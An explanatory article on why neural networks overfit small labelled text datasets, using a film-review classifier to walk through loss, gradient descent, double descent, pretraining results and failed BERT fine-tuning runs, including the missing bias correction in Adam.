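# Why language models overfit small labelled datasets, and how the sample efficiency of pretrained models is measured

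## Labelled data, pretraining and fine-tuning

Text classification means sorting texts into fixed categories, such as spam and ordinary mail, or sports news and business news. A program usually learns to do this from labelled examples, which are texts paired with the answer the program should give. A large neural network that starts from random settings and trains on only a few hundred labelled examples usually classifies every training text correctly but gets many new ones wrong. This is called overfitting, which means fitting the training examples in a way that makes predictions on new examples worse than they could be. The same network can often learn the task from the same few hundred examples if it first trains on a large amount of ordinary unlabelled text. This earlier stage is called pretraining, and researchers often express its value as how many fewer labelled examples the network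 needs.

Suppose a film website wants to sort its readers' reviews into favourable and unfavourable. An editor has labelled 200 of them. The classifier has to work on the unlabelled reviews, of which there are perhaps a hundred thousand, and on the new ones that arrive every day.

### Why labels are scarce and text is not

Labelling takes time because someone has to read each example. At two minutes a review, the editor needs under seven hours to label 200 reviews, but would need more than 800 to label 25,000. Harder judgements need more people. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes a set of about 433,000 labelled sentence pairs. The researchers hired 387 workers through a crowdsourcing platform to write new sentences to go with existing ones. Four more workers per pair then relabelled the 40,000 pairs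 meant for evaluation. All five labels matched for only 58% of those pairs, so even labels that take this much work contain some noise.

Some texts come with ratings that can be converted into labels, so nobody has to read the texts to label them. Stanford's *Large Movie Review Dataset*, which most researchers call IMDb after the website it draws on, has 25,000 reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, all labelled this way. According to the description in Hugging Face's *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, a review with four stars or fewer out of ten counts as negative and one with seven or more as positive. The labelled sets leave out the reviews in between, which makes the task easier than our website's task. Most tasks, such as classifying contract clauses, have no existing ratings to convert.

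Unlabelled text is abundant. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes snapshots of the web, each with billions of pages. These snapshots are the main training material for open language models, according to *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026). C4, a filtered English collection drawn from Common Crawl, holds 156 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of a word).

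### What a language model predicts

A language model takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. After "so long and thanks for", a good model gives "all" a high probability and "of" a low one. Some models, such as BERT, instead predict a hidden word from the words on both sides of it. Jurafsky and Martin call both kinds of training self-supervised because the text already contains the right answer. The computer hides a word, compares the model's prediction with the real one, and corrects the model, so nobody has to label the text.

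Training a neural network changes a set of numbers called weights. The network consists of many small computing units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and passes on the result. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model, has 405 billion parameters, which are its weights together with some added constants.

A single unit can already classify film reviews. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, work through one that has six inputs, among them the number of positive words in the review and the number of negative words. Their sample review has three positive words and two negative ones. The weight on positive words is 2.5 and the weight on negative words is −5.0, so these two inputs contribute 7.5 and −10. The other inputs and a constant add about 3.33, for a total of 0.83. A fixed function, the sigmoid, then squeezes any total into the range from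 0 to 1:

probability of "favourable" = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.83)) ≈ 0.70

A person chose what this small classifier counts. A large network has many similar units arranged in layers, with each layer taking the previous layer's results as its inputs, and training determines what those units pick out in the text.

### Loss and gradient descent

Training needs a measure of how wrong that 0.70 is. The usual one is cross-entropy loss. For one review it is

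loss = −ln(*p*)

where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct label. If the review was favourable, the loss is −ln(0.70), or 0.36. If it was unfavourable, the correct label had a probability of only 0.30 and the loss is 1.2. Confidence widens the gap. A model that puts 0.99 on the right label has a loss of 0.01, and one that puts 0.99 on the wrong label has a loss of 4.6. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two labels has a loss of 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, on every review. A training loss that hovers around that value on a balanced two-class task means the model is still guessing.

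Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is a less sensitive measure because it depends only on which label has the higher probability. If a model is wrong about a review and its probability for the wrong label rises from 0.6 to 0.99, accuracy doesn't change, but the loss on that review rises from 0.9 to 4.6. A model can therefore be getting worse by one measure but not by the other. Pretraining uses the same loss, with the hidden word in place of the label.

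Gradient descent is the procedure that lowers the loss. For every weight it computes the gradient, meaning how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets how much the weights change at each step. If it is too high, the weights overshoot good values, and if it is too low, training takes too long.

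Jurafsky and Martin show one step of gradient descent on a simplified version of their review classifier. Its only inputs are the two word counts, both weights and the constant start at zero, and the learning rate is 0.1. The review is favourable and contains three positive words and two negative ones. The classifier initially gives a probability of 0.5 that the review is favourable. The gradient for each weight is the prediction minus the true value of 1, times the input, which gives −1.5 for positive words and −1.0 for negative words. The gradient for the constant is −0.5. One step moves the weights to 0.15 and 0.10 and the constant to 0.05. For the same review, the predicted probability is then 0.67, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40.

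The step worked, but it also raised the weight on negative words. Because one favourable review happened to contain two of them, the classifier now treats negative words as a sign of praise. Only other reviews can correct that. Accidents of this kind largely cancel out over enough reviews, but many remain when there are only a few.

### Epochs, batches and random seeds

In practice, each step uses the average gradient over a small batch of examples. One pass through all the training examples is an epoch. *On the Stability of Fine-tuning BERT* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and Klakow, 2020) gives the recipe that was then the default for BERT: batches of 16, three epochs, and a learning rate that rises from zero to 0.00002 over the first tenth of the steps and then falls back to zero. This recipe takes 39 steps on our 200 reviews, or 13 per epoch, and more than 73,000 steps on the roughly 393,000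 training pairs that Williams and colleagues collected. A small dataset therefore gives the model less to learn from and, unless someone raises the number of epochs, fewer training steps.

Several things in a training run depend on chance, including the order of the examples and the starting values of any new weights. A random seed is the number that fixes all of these. Two runs with the same data and settings but different seeds produce different classifiers, and on small datasets the difference can be large enough that one run is weak evidence of how well a setting works. Mosbach and colleagues trained with 25 seeds for each setting they compared.

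### Training, validation and test sets

The loss on the editor's 200 reviews doesn't measure how well the classifier will do on a new review, so researchers need to keep some labelled examples out of training. They usually use a training set to fit the weights, a validation set (called a development set in many papers) to choose the learning rate or decide when to stop training, and a test set to get the final score. The test set is separate because a score on examples that guided those choices tends to overestimate how well the classifier does on new ones.

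If the editor splits the 200 labelled reviews into 160 for training and 40 for validation, each validation review accounts for 2.5 percentage points of measured accuracy. A classifier that is right 80% of the time will typically score about six points too high or too low by chance. Using more reviews for validation would make the estimate more reliable but leave fewer for training.

The sets must also be separate in content. In IMDb, no film appears in both the training set and the test set, so a classifier gains little by associating a particular title or character with praise. The WNLI dataset, one of nine English tasks that *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) assembled as a common test for language systems, lacks this separation. Some sentences in its development set also appear in its training set, and a model that memorises the training labels will give the wrong answer for the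 matching development examples. For several other GLUE tasks, the test labels are private, and researchers have to upload their predictions to get a score. Partly for that reason, studies of small datasets often report development-set scores instead.

Scores also have to be compared with a baseline. In MRPC, one of the GLUE datasets, 68% of the examples have the same label, so a program that always gives that label is 68% accurate without having learned anything about language. Researchers therefore often report an F1 score beside accuracy on such data. F1 combines the share of examples marked positive that really are positive with the share of real positives that the program finds. Other papers give the error rate, which is the share of wrong answers.

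### Two kinds of network

Most work on this subject uses two network designs. One is the recurrent network, which reads a text one token at a time and carries forward a list of numbers as a running record of what came before. The LSTM (long short-term memory), a widely used recurrent design, adds gates that control how much of that record to keep, overwrite and pass on at each step.

The transformer, the most widely used design today, processes a text's tokens in parallel through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates each token's numbers with a weighted mix of other tokens' numbers, so the first word of a long review can directly affect the numbers for the last.

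### Three ways to get a classifier

The website could train a network from scratch, which means starting with all its weights random and training it on the labelled reviews alone. The network then has to learn every weight from the 200 reviews. At first, "dull" and "gripping" are arbitrary tokens, and the network can learn the difference between them only from the reviews that contain them.

Alternatively, the site could use a pretrained model and keep its weights frozen. The model turns each review into a list of numbers, its internal state, and a new output layer called the classifier head turns that list into a label. The head's weights start at random values and are the only ones trained. If the internal state has 1,000 numbers, a head for two classes has about 2,000 weights, while the network underneath may have hundreds of millions, so the reviews have to determine far fewer weights.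 But the head can only use what the internal state already contains, and if pretraining left the relevant distinction hard to extract from that state, training the head longer won't fix it.

Fine-tuning uses the same kind of head but also continues to train the pretrained weights. In *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification* (Howard and Ruder, 2018), the classifier is a pretrained LSTM with two new layers on top, and only those two layers start with random weights. The whole model can now adapt to how this site's readers write, but the 200 reviews can once again change every weight, including those that hold whatever the model gained from pretraining.

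More broadly, "fine-tuning" can mean further word-prediction training on unlabelled text from a new field, which Jurafsky and Martin also call continued pretraining. Howard and Ruder do this first, on text from the target task, and then train the classifier. For our website, that extra stage could use the hundred thousand unlabelled reviews. A method said to need only a few labels may therefore also have used a lot of unlabelled text from the task.

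Current models can also do many tasks without labelled examples, though such examples still help on specialised tasks. To classify a review, for example, the user can write a prompt such as "The sentiment of this review is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Adding a few labelled reviews to the prompt often improves the results. Researchers call this in-context learning, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

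### Datasets that recur

Six public datasets are often used in experiments on small training sets, including IMDb, AG News and TREC-6. Zhang, Zhao and LeCun built AG News for *Character-level Convolutional Networks for Text Classification* (2015) because most open datasets were quite small. They used the four largest categories from a collection of nearly 500,000 news articles. *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), an early version of the same paper, lists the categories as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech, with 30,000 training items in each. TREC-6 consists of short factual questions that people sorted by hand into six broad classes according to the kind of answer each one calls for. The questions average about ten words, according to Hugging Face.

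The remaining three datasets contain pairs of sentences. MRPC pairs come from online news, and the task is to decide whether the two sentences mean the same thing. In RTE and MNLI, the task is to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, meaning that the second must be true if the first is. RTE has two labels, entailed and not entailed. MNLI, which Williams and colleagues built, divides the second label into contradiction and neutral, where neutral means that the second sentence may or may not be true. In one MNLI pair, the first sentence is "I am a lacto-vegetarian" and the second is "I enjoy eating cheese too much to abstain from dairy". The official label is neutral, though at least one annotator chose entailment.

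| Dataset | Task | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| IMDb | Film review: positive or negative | 25,000 |
| AG News | News item: one of four topics | 120,000 |
| TREC-6 | Question: one of six types | 5,500 |
| RTE | Sentence pair: entailed or not | about 2,500 |
| MRPC | Sentence pair: same meaning or not | about 3,700 |
| MNLI | Sentence pair: entailed, neutral or contradictory | about 393,000 |

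Most of these are far bigger than the editor's 200 reviews. Researchers make small training sets by drawing a few hundred examples at random from the big ones. They can train the same model on 100, 1,000 and 25,000 examples and compare the results on one large test set. With 25,000 test reviews, the random choice of test examples changes the score by only a fraction of a percentage point, so nearly all the difference between two runs comes from the training.

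## Why a network trained from scratch overfits a few hundred texts

Suppose the film website trains a network from scratch on 160 of the editor's reviews and holds back the other 40. After a few dozen epochs, the network labels all 160 correctly but gets 16 of the 40 wrong. Its training error is 0%, and its error on unseen reviews is 40%, not much better than tossing a coin. The difference between these two errors is the generalisation gap.

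The usual symptom of overfitting is a wide gap between a classifier's performance on the training examples and its performance on new ones. An underfitting classifier does badly on both. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, attribute underfitting to choosing from a set of classifiers so restricted that even the best one is poor. A large network can also do badly on its training examples because the training run failed, which is a separate problem with different remedies.

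The gap between training error and test error doesn't measure how good a classifier is. A classifier that calls every review favourable may misclassify half the training reviews and half the new ones, so it has no gap but is useless. A network with a training error of 0% and a test error of 10% has a gap of ten points and may be excellent. To show that the network overfits, one has to show that a different fit to the same examples, perhaps from stopping training earlier, would have done better on new text.

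### Cues that work by chance

Most words in a film review have no bearing on the verdict. Take 100 reviews, 50 of them favourable, and a neutral word such as "Tuesday" that occurs in exactly five. There are 75,287,520 ways to pick five reviews out of 100. In 2,118,760 of them all five are favourable, and in just as many all five are unfavourable. If chance alone decides where the word turns up, then

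probability that all five are in one class = 2 × 2,118,760 / 75,287,520 ≈ 0.056

Any one neutral word is unlikely to occur in only one class by chance, but reviews contain a lot of words. If 1,000 neutral words each occur in exactly five reviews, about 56 of them will occur in only one class. Each of those 56 perfectly predicts the label of the training reviews that contain it. An average new review contains about three of them, and each points to the wrong label as often as to the right one.

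Genuine cues can look less reliable than these accidental ones. Suppose that four out of five reviews containing "dull" are unfavourable. The chance that five such reviews are all unfavourable is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the other 67% of cases, at least one of the five is favourable (perhaps because it says "never dull"), and "dull" then looks less reliable than 56 words that match the labels only by chance.

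When there are few training texts, gradient descent can change the weight of a neutral word more than that of an informative one. Suppose a classifier has one weight per word, all starting at zero, so it first gives every review a probability of 0.5. If the first step averages over all 100 reviews, each word's weight moves in proportion to the number of favourable reviews that contain it minus the number of unfavourable ones. A neutral word found in five favourable reviews and no unfavourable ones moves up by five units, while "dull", found in one favourable review and four unfavourable ones, moves down by three.

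With 10,000 reviews, a word that occurs in 5% of them occurs in 500. If the word is neutral, the probability that all 500 are in one class is less than 1 in 10¹⁵⁰, and fewer than one neutral word in 100,000 will be split 60–40 or more unevenly. In the first step of gradient descent, a neutral word's weight now typically moves by about 22 units either way, while the weight of "dull" moves by about 300. The larger collection also contains new rare words that occur in only five reviews, and about 6% of those will again occur in only one class. But each of them appears in only one new review in 2,000, usually alongside more common words with reliable weights.

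A network that reads whole texts can also use word pairs, word order, length and punctuation, so it has far more accidental cues than single words alone provide.

### The argument from the number of weights

A common explanation of overfitting starts from the size of the network:

1. The network has far more weights than there are labelled examples.
2. Many different settings of the weights therefore fit every training label.
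3. Most of those settings give wrong answers on new texts.
4. Training will therefore end at a setting that gives wrong answers on new texts.

There is good evidence that many settings of a network's weights fit the same small dataset. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) proved that a two-layer network with 2*n* + *d* weights can fit any labels for *n* examples of *d* numbers each. For 200 reviews, each represented by 1,000 numbers, 1,400 weights are enough.

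Measurements of storage capacity also suggest that a network can easily memorise a few hundred labels. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained transformers on random sequences of tokens, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that the networks stored about 3.6 bits per weight. A label that is either favourable or unfavourable carries at most one bit, so 200 labels would take up fewer than 60 weights at that rate. Storing labels isn't quite the same task as storing sequences, but a network with 100 million weights could store 360 million bits, over a million times what the labels require.

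Most settings that fit the training labels do badly on the new reviews, at least if every labelling of those reviews counts equally. A network this large can fit the 160 training labels together with any labels on the other 40 reviews. There are 2⁴⁰ ways to label those 40, and nearly all of them get a large share wrong.

The conclusion doesn't follow, though, unless training picks among the fitting settings more or less blindly. Statistical learning theory, the classical mathematics of this subject, doesn't supply that step. Its results are guarantees that training error will be close to test error under certain conditions. In a simple case of a bound that Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, sets out, a training procedure chooses among *N* possible classifiers using *n* examples. With 95% confidence,

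test error ≤ training error + √((ln *N* + 3) / 2*n*)

With 1,000 possible classifiers and 200 examples, the last term is about 0.16, so a classifier with no training errors should be wrong on at most 16% of new reviews. A network with 100 million weights, each stored in 16 bits, has 2 to the power of 1.6 billion possible settings. The last term then exceeds 1,600, and since no error rate can be higher than 1, the bound gives no information. As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that the network will fail. The classical guarantees have to hold for every possible distribution of data, including ones unlike any real film reviews.

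### Networks that memorise random labels

Large networks might avoid overfitting if gradient descent only ever reached a small, simple part of what they can represent. Zhang and colleagues tested this possibility on CIFAR10, a set of 50,000 training images in ten classes. They trained several networks on the true labels, then trained the same networks again, with the same settings, after replacing every training label with a random one. The table shows results for two of the networks, trained without any of the usual measures against overfitting. Small Inception is a convolutional network, which scans an image with small filters. The plain network connects every unit in a layer to every unit in the next.

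| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | True | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | Random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | True | 100% | 52.39% |
| Plain, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | Random | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy is 10%, the same as guessing. The networks still fitted every training label, so gradient descent can reach settings that only memorise the data, and training cannot be relied on to avoid them. This also undermines the argument that a network overfits because it has many weights, because the same network, with the same perfect training score, classified about 86% of new images correctly after training on the true labels and 10% after training on random ones.

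The two designs have about the same number of weights, and both fitted the same true labels perfectly, yet one was 33 percentage points more accurate on new images. In both networks, many settings of the weights fit the training data, and the design affected which of these gradient descent reached.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the random-label result shows only that explanations based on the architecture alone are usually too weak, not that deep networks can't generalise. Researchers sometimes overinterpret the result.

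Zhang and colleagues also examined regularisation, which covers techniques that discourage overfitting. Weight decay pulls every weight slightly towards zero during training. Dropout sets a random share of the numbers inside the network to zero at each training step. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the examples, such as cropped images. On ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network was 77.84% accurate with all three techniques and 59.80% accurate with none. Regularisation helped a good deal, but the network had learned a lot without it, since random guessing would score 0.1%. With both dropout and weight decay, the network still fitted 91% of a set of random labels.

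### When larger networks do better

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, quote a standard textbook's warning that "a model with zero training error is overfit to the training data". In the classical picture, test error first falls as a model gets larger, because the model can represent more of the real pattern, and then rises as the model starts to fit chance patterns in the training data. The researchers found this rise and fall up to the size at which the model can just fit every training example. Beyond that size, test error fell again, often below its earlier minimum, producing a curve they named double descent.

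One of their experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a simple network in which only the last layer was trainable. With 10,000 trainable features, just enough for a perfect fit, the network did no better than guessing. With more features, it improved dramatically. Their explanation is that a model with just enough features has essentially one way to fit the data, even if that fit is contorted. A larger model has many ways to fit the same data, and the usual training methods tend to find a smoother one. They illustrated this by fitting curves through ten points. The curve built from 4,000 features was visibly smoother than the one built from 40, and its coefficients were smaller overall.

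Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, found the same shape in larger networks, including transformers trained to translate. Mislabelled examples made the peak sharper. Near the peak, extra data could make results worse. Some sizes of transformer did worse when trained on 18,000 German–English sentence pairs than on 4,000, because the larger set brought them closer to the limit of what they could fit.

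A network with 100 million weights and 200 labelled reviews is far past that limit. If double descent holds there, cutting the network to ten million weights wouldn't fix the overfitting and might make it slightly worse. But we can't tell from the curve how low the error will eventually go. It can fall far below its peak and still leave the network wrong about a third of the time.

According to *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), double descent generally doesn't appear in studies of how language models improve with size, possibly because measures such as stopping training early remove it. Morris and colleagues did find it in text, at the point where a dataset contained more information than the network could store.

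Recent work suggests that a larger language model can do worse or better than a smaller one, depending on how it is trained. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained models on a fixed 200 million tokens of web text, repeated over several epochs. With the standard amount of weight decay, a model with 1.4 billion weights predicted new text worse than one with 600 million, even after tuning the learning rate and number of epochs for each. When they also tuned weight decay, the best value for the largest models was about 30 times the standard one, and the loss on new text fell steadily with every increase in size. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, estimate the extra loss that comes from repeating the same text, and find that strong weight decay cuts their measure of this overfitting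 by about 70%. The models in both papers predict the next word and don't classify texts. Still, Kim and colleagues' result weakens the argument that a network overfits because it has too many weights, since larger models did better on the same text once weight decay was tuned.

### When a perfect fit does no harm

Real labels contain mistakes. If the editor has mislabelled ten of the 200 reviews, a network that fits every label has learned ten wrong answers. This matters only to the extent that those answers affect its predictions on other reviews.

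*Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which errors in the training data do almost no harm to a model that predicts a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Of all the sets of weights that fit the data exactly, the model uses the one with the smallest overall size. The errors are nearly harmless only if the inputs can vary in many more unimportant ways than there are examples. The model can then absorb each error through small adjustments to many weights that hardly affect its other predictions.

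*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts methods by what happens to test error as the number of training examples grows without limit. Overfitting is benign if the error approaches the best achievable, catastrophic if it approaches that of random guessing, and tempered if it settles in between. The researchers trained actual networks to tell animals from vehicles after flipping some of the training labels. When the networks trained until they fitted every label, overfitting was tempered. The more labels had been flipped, the more mistakes the networks made on new images, and a larger training set didn't remove this effect. Stopping training early made overfitting benign. These categories describe very large datasets, so they don't establish what happens with 200 reviews, but the results are a good reason not to assume that a perfect fit is harmless.

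The name "benign overfitting" is disputed because overfitting ordinarily implies bad predictions. Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation", where interpolation means fitting the training data exactly. Their term is clearer, because a perfect fit that doesn't worsen predictions on new text isn't overfitting.

Researchers also disagree about why training so often finds a good fit. Wilson argues that there is little mystery. A flexible model overfits if it favours none of the solutions that fit the data, but it needn't overfit if it favours simple ones. His example is a 15th-order polynomial, a curve that can bend many times, with a penalty that is larger for higher-order terms. At every training set size he tried, it did at least as well as both a rigid 2nd-order curve and a 15th-order curve without the penalty. He adds that mathematical bounds from well before deep learning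 cover such cases, because they allow some classifiers to be treated as more plausible than others in advance.

Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that calling a solution simple doesn't explain why it should be right. Whether a solution counts as simple depends on how one describes it, and they know of no theorem that links the simplicity of an individual classifier to good predictions without a further assumption about the problem. Wilson's bounds are informative only if the preference for simple solutions suits the data.

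In the film reviews, a preference for small weights treats "dull" and "Tuesday" alike if the two words occur equally often. With only 100 reviews, "Tuesday" may well fit the labels better by chance. To tell the two words apart, the network needs either many more labelled reviews or some earlier information about the words.

### Dai and Le's experiment on Rotten Tomatoes

In *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, Dai and Le (2015) tried both random and pretrained starting weights for an LSTM classifier on 10,662 labelled sentences from Rotten Tomatoes film reviews, averaging 22 words each. They used 80% of the sentences, about 8,500, for training. Although this training set has over 40 times as many labelled examples as our editor has, Dai and Le report that their methods tended to "severely overfit" it.

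They countered this with very heavy dropout. At each training step, they removed a random half of the words in each sentence, leaving about 11 of the average 22. Each remaining word entered the network as an embedding, a list of 512 numbers, and dropout set 95% of those numbers to zero, leaving about 26. The selection changed from step to step, and the network saw complete sentences only when classifying new ones. An accidental cue is then missing about half the time, so the network can't rely on it alone to fit a sentence. For the longer reviews in IMDb, dropping 80% of the embedding numbers had worked well.

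Dai and Le pretrained the LSTM either as a language model or as an autoencoder, which learns to read a whole text and then reproduce it. They also tested pretraining only the embeddings, with the program word2vec, and starting the rest of the network from random weights.

| What was pretrained | Text used for pretraining | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None | 20.3% |
| Whole LSTM, as autoencoder | The same small dataset | 20.3% |
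| Whole LSTM, as language model | The same small dataset | 21.7% |
| Embeddings only | Google News | 20.5% |
| Whole LSTM, as autoencoder | Unlabelled IMDb reviews | 18.6% |
| Whole LSTM, as autoencoder | 7.9 million Amazon film reviews | 16.7% |
| Embeddings only | Amazon reviews | 23.3% |

Pretraining on the small dataset itself did not help at first, although further tuning reduced the autoencoder version's error to 19.3%. A much simpler classifier based on words and word pairs had an error of 20.6%, so the LSTM trained from scratch had almost no advantage despite its size. With about 1,070 test sentences, chance shifts an error rate of 20% by a little over one point in either direction, and Dai and Le give a single figure for each method. The differences among the first four rows are therefore too small to interpret. The fall from 20.3% to 16.7%, which came with the additional text, is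 less likely to be due to chance.

That fall is also hard to explain by the number of weights, because the autoencoder version had the same design and the same labelled sentences whether it was pretrained on the small dataset or on the Amazon reviews. Pretraining didn't make the network less able to memorise, either. On IMDb, Dai and Le found that pretrained LSTMs could quickly and easily reach a perfect score on the training set. With dropout to limit overfitting, the autoencoder version had a test error of 7.24%, against 13.5% for a tuned LSTM trained from scratch, but part of that difference came from the unpretrained network's unstable training on long reviews.

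For Rotten Tomatoes, the researchers could also compare extra unlabelled text with extra labels. Another team had obtained labels for 215,154 phrases from the sentences, and its best network had an error of 14.6%. Pretraining on the 7.9 million Amazon reviews brought the LSTM's error to within about two points of that without any additional labels. When only the embeddings were pretrained on those reviews, the error was 23.3%, higher than with no pretraining, so the gain depended on also pretraining the weights that combine words into sentences.

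## Failed training runs that look like overfitting

Pretraining doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning will work. Suppose the film website fine-tunes BERT-large, a version of BERT with 24 layers and 340 million weights, on 160 labelled reviews. It does this twice with different random seeds, and each time the classifier gets only 21 of the 40 validation reviews right. Both runs look like overfitting, but only the first classifier fitted the training reviews. It labels all 160 correctly, with a training loss of 0.01. The second classifier still has a training loss of 0.69 and gets about half of the training reviews wrong, so it can't have overfitted them.

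The second run is a failed run, which means it did no better than always guessing the most common label. The usual remedies for overfitting, such as stopping earlier or using more dropout, make it even harder for such a run to learn. A failed run may need only more training steps, a lower learning rate or another seed, whereas the first classifier probably needs more labelled reviews.

### Checking the training loss

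To tell the two problems apart, one can measure the average loss on the training examples at the end of the run and compare it with the loss of a program that ignores the text. The best such a program can do is give each label a probability equal to its share of the training set. With two equally common labels its loss is 0.69, and with three it is ln 3, or 1.10. In MRPC, where 68% of the examples have the same label, it is

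−(0.68 × ln 0.68 + 0.32 × ln 0.32) ≈ 0.63

If the training loss ends near this value, the run has failed. If it ends near zero and the validation score is still poor, the classifier has fitted the training examples but doesn't generalise. A loss in between often means training stopped too soon. This check needs no extra labels.

Mosbach and colleagues plotted ten failed runs on RTE, and in all ten the training loss stayed close to its starting value throughout. Failed runs can often be identified early. Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, fine-tuned BERT-large 2,100 times on four datasets. On CoLA, which tests whether a model can tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, they could recognise failed runs halfway through the first of three epochs. They suggest starting many runs and abandoning the worst. On MRPC, the best way to use the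 computing time of 20 full runs was to start 41 and continue only the 11 most promising after 30% of the training.

### Too few examples or too few steps

When Mosbach and colleagues began their work, the most common explanation for failed runs was that the datasets were too small. But with the default three epochs, a small dataset also means few training steps. To separate the effect of dataset size from that of training length, they drew 1,000 training examples each from MRPC, CoLA and QNLI (where the model decides whether a sentence contains the answer to a question) and fine-tuned BERT-large on each sample with 25 seeds.

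Three epochs on 1,000 examples take only 189 steps, and many more of these runs failed than runs on the full datasets. The researchers then trained on the same small samples for as many steps as three epochs on the full dataset would take, about 690 for MRPC, 1,600 for CoLA and 19,600 for QNLI. No run failed on MRPC or QNLI, and only one failed on CoLA. Since the number of examples hadn't changed, a shortage of examples can't explain the failures on its own.

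Accuracy was still lower than with the full datasets. Mosbach and colleagues give exact figures for a fourth dataset, SciTail, which contains pairs of sentences from science questions. Always guessing the most common label gives 63% accuracy. The standard deviation in the table is in percentage points and measures how far a typical run is from the mean.

| SciTail training examples | Epochs | Mean accuracy | Best run | Standard deviation |
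|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 23,600 | 3 | 95.1% | 96.0% | 0.4 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 69.8% | 89.4% | 17.9 |
| 1,000 | 71 | 87.5% | 89.1% | 0.9 |

With three epochs, cutting the dataset to 1,000 examples lowered mean accuracy by 25.3 points. Training for 71 epochs recovered 17.7 of those points without new labels, so only the remaining 7.6 came from having fewer examples. Comparing only the first two rows would make the extra 22,600 labels look more than three times as valuable as they were. The best three-epoch run was about as accurate as the best 71-epoch run, which suggests that 1,000 examples were enough for 89% accuracy whenever training worked.

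### Vanishing gradients

Mosbach and colleagues also recorded the size of the gradients in each layer during one failed run and one successful run on RTE. A network computes its gradients from the output back to the first layer, and each layer rescales the gradient it passes on. If every layer halved the gradient, 24 layers would shrink it by a factor of about 17 million.

In the failed run, only the top layers had sizeable gradients. The gradients in the bottom layers had almost vanished, so most of the network barely changed while the top layers changed a lot. The successful run also started with small gradients, but they began to grow after about 70 steps, and by the end they were nearly 100 times as large as in the failed run. The researchers saw the same pattern in RoBERTa and ALBERT, two models closely related to BERT.

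The standard remedy for a network trained from scratch is to choose random starting weights that keep the numbers passing through each layer at a similar scale. This doesn't work for fine-tuning because it would overwrite the pretrained weights.

Comparing two runs can't establish whether vanishing gradients cause the failure or only accompany it. Mosbach and colleagues argue that the underlying problem is optimisation, the search for weights that lower the training loss. They argue that catastrophic forgetting, the loss of abilities gained in pretraining, results from the failure. The best evidence for their view is that changing the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, prevents most failures.

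### The missing correction in Adam

Most researchers fine-tune BERT with Adam, a form of gradient descent that Kingma and Ba introduced in *Adam* (2014). Instead of using only the current gradient, Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient (*m*) and one of its square (*v*):

*m* = 0.9 × previous *m* + 0.1 × gradient

*v* = 0.999 × previous *v* + 0.001 × gradient²

change in weight = −learning rate × *m* / √*v*

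Dividing by √*v* keeps the changes at a similar size for weights with large gradients and weights with small ones. (Adam also adds a tiny constant to √*v* to avoid dividing by zero.)

The difficulty is that both averages start at zero. Suppose the gradient is 1 at every step, so that both averages ought to be 1. After the first step *m* is only 0.1 and *v* is only 0.001. The ratio *m*/√*v* is then 3.16, and the weight moves about three times as far as it should. After *t* steps, *m* has reached 1 − 0.9^*t* and *v* has reached 1 − 0.999^*t*. Kingma and Ba therefore divide each average by the matching expression. Together, the two divisions multiply the change in the weight by

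correction factor = √(1 − 0.999^*t*) / (1 − 0.9^*t*)

| Step | Correction factor | Uncorrected change ÷ corrected change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 1.3 |

Adam's average of the gradient catches up within a few dozen steps, but its average of the squared gradient takes thousands. Until then, Adam without bias correction divides by too small a number and moves the weights too far.

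Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2020) point out in *Revisiting Few-Sample BERT Fine-Tuning* that BERT's developers left the correction out and that several widely used software libraries copied them. In a 39-step run on the editor's 200 reviews, every uncorrected change is at least three times too large, and the last is still five times too large. Zhang and colleagues' three epochs on the full MNLI dataset take about 37,000 steps, and for roughly the last nine tenths of them the correction would shrink each change by less than 1%.

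The default recipe's warm-up, the gradual rise in the learning rate, is too short on a small dataset to make up for the missing correction. On RTE, with batches of 16, it ends after about 47 steps, when the learning rate is at its peak and uncorrected weight updates are still 4.6 times too large.

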